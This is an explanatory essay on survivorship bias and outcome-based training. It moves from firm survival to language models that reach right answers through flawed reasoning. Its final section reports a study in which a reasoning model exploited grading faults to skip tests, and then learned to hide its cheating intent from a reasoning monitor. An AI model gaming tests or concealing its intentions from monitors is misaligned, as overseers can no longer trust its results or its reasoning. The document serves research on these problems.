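Suppose 1,000 cautious firms each earn $1 million a year. Another 1,000 bold firms take a large risk. Half of them earn $11 million, and the other half lose $9 million and go bankrupt, so the bold firms also average $1 million. A year later, an observer who sees only the surviving firms finds that the cautious ones earn $1 million each and the 500 bold ones earn $11 million each, so boldness seems to be worth $10 million a year. Studying more survivors would make the observer more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

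The effect on the industry depends on which firms newcomers copy. Caution spreads if they copy survivors at random, because twice as many cautious firms survive. If they copy only the most profitable survivors, boldness spreads and half of the imitators go bankrupt. Selecting on survival alone therefore avoids a mistake managers make when they read about successful companies, which is to copy the most profitable ones.

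In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) traces the idea to a seminar Denrell attended on people who had started several companies. The speaker said they were unusually persistent and good at winning support for projects that others doubted. Denrell thought that a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, because someone who gives up early or can't raise money loses very little. He also argued that people call the same behaviour visionary after a success and reckless after a failure.

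Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed that as selection gets stricter, the average skill of survivors can rise at first and later fall. For example, suppose that half of 1,000 firms are skilled, and that skilled firms score 1 and the rest score 0. Ten firms, five of them skilled, also have lasting good luck, such as a patent that turned out to be valuable, which adds 10 to their scores. Removing every firm that scores 0 leaves 505 firms, of which 99% are skilled. Raising the standard until ten firms remain leaves the ten lucky ones, and half of those are skilled.

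### Right answers from faulty steps

A solution to a math problem can contain a mistake and still end with the right answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happened in models with 70 billion parameters. They trained one model to imitate human-written solutions. Another started with five worked examples in its prompt. In each of several rounds, it wrote 96 solutions to each problem and was then trained on those that ended with the right answer.

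The two models gave wrong answers about equally often, 22.3% of the time after imitation and 23.5% after training on outcomes. But when people checked the solutions with right answers, they found at least one faulty step in 11.4% of the imitating model's solutions and 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's. The size of this gap is uncertain because the checkers often disagreed. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if both checkers had to find a fault, and rise to 31.7% if one was enough.

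In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly multiplied 3 by 2, wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day", and doubled this to get 12. That sentence makes no sense, but the answer was still correct, so training on outcomes did not penalize it.

Outcomes were more useful when Uesato and colleagues used them to train a grader. The grader learned to predict after each step whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, and matched the correctness of the final answers only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the grader found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer itself. When they used it to select which solutions the second model trained on, the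 share of right answers with faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. (The grader also chose the final solution in both of these tests.)

They warned that this might not work outside mathematics. Mistakes in mathematics usually lead to wrong answers, but a program that tries to please its users, for example, might get better ratings by manipulating them.

### Whether training improves the reasoning

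More recent studies disagree about what happens to a model's reasoning during pass-or-fail training. Wen and colleagues used their judge model to check a model's reasoning as it trained on about 17,000 maths problems. Among attempts with right answers, the share with sound reasoning rose throughout training, starting from the first steps. Within 20 training steps, the model also produced more solutions with both sound reasoning and right answers on a competition that wasn't part of the training.

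However, a substantial share of attempts at the easier problems still contained flawed reasoning after 180 training steps, even though nearly all of them passed. GRPO can do little to correct these flaws, because every score is zero when every attempt in a group passes. The trained model also showed no improvement on Minerva, a set of questions that includes many physics problems.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether models use the reasoning they write. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of task, mostly puzzles and exercises in logic or algorithms. To measure how much an answer depended on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning short after each token and recalculated the probability of the model's final answer:

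CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability of that answer after k tokens of reasoning, p_T is its probability after all T tokens, and JS measures how far apart the two are. If the model's answer is effectively fixed before it writes any reasoning, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is close to zero.

A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is enough without the question. The researchers removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if that model gave the same answer both times.

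Accuracy generally improved with training, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Yu and colleagues then trained models to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, these models did about as well as those that reasoned, averaging 5 points higher. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned scored 18 points higher.

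These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies tested different things. Wen and colleagues tested whether the written steps were correct, mostly on competition problems that a model can rarely solve without writing them out, whereas Yu and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on the steps, on tasks that a model can often learn to answer directly. In the examples Yu and colleagues examined, the model trained on a geometry task wrote out explicit calculations leading to the answer, but on a task about rearranging a grid of numbers it restated the instructions in general terms and then gave the answer.

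Low scores on these measures show that someone who reads the reasoning to check the model may be reading something that had no effect on the answer. They don't prove that the model used a bad method, since it may have calculated the answer correctly without writing the steps down. A short explanation can also fail the sufficiency test because it refers to something like "the second row", which makes sense only to a reader who has the question.

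On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate a stronger model's explanations, without the final answers. After 64 explanations and the usual pass-or-fail training, causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the explanations, and accuracy also rose. In another experiment, they added either measure to the reward, which raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. Because a model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, they also tested a stricter version that removed such copies, and the score still rose.

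### A program that skipped its tests

A model may also pass by interfering with the test. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a reasoning model that found two faults in the grading software while being trained on programming tasks. One let it end the program before all the tests had run, and the other let it skip them. Either way, the grader recorded a pass. These tricks worked on nearly every task, however hard, and the model came to use them widely. The researchers discovered this by having another model read its reasoning, and then repaired the faults.

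Developers can't repair faults they don't know about, but they can inspect some of the attempts that pass. In the earlier example, suppose inspectors always recognise a shortcut and change its pass to a fail. Checking a little over 5% of passing attempts would then bring the shortcut's pass rate below the 90% rate for sound work. On a harder task, where sound work passes only 30% of the time, they would have to check more than 68%. If they also missed half of the shortcuts, even checking every passing attempt wouldn't be enough, because shortcuts would still pass 47.5% of the time. With a heavier penalty, such as a score of −10 instead of 0 for each shortcut caught, catching 7% of them would be enough.

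Inspection works only while inspectors can recognise shortcuts. Baker and colleagues tested this by penalising a model whenever the monitoring model found signs in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. After enough training, the model still exploited the tests but no longer wrote that it intended to, and the monitor caught far less of the cheating.
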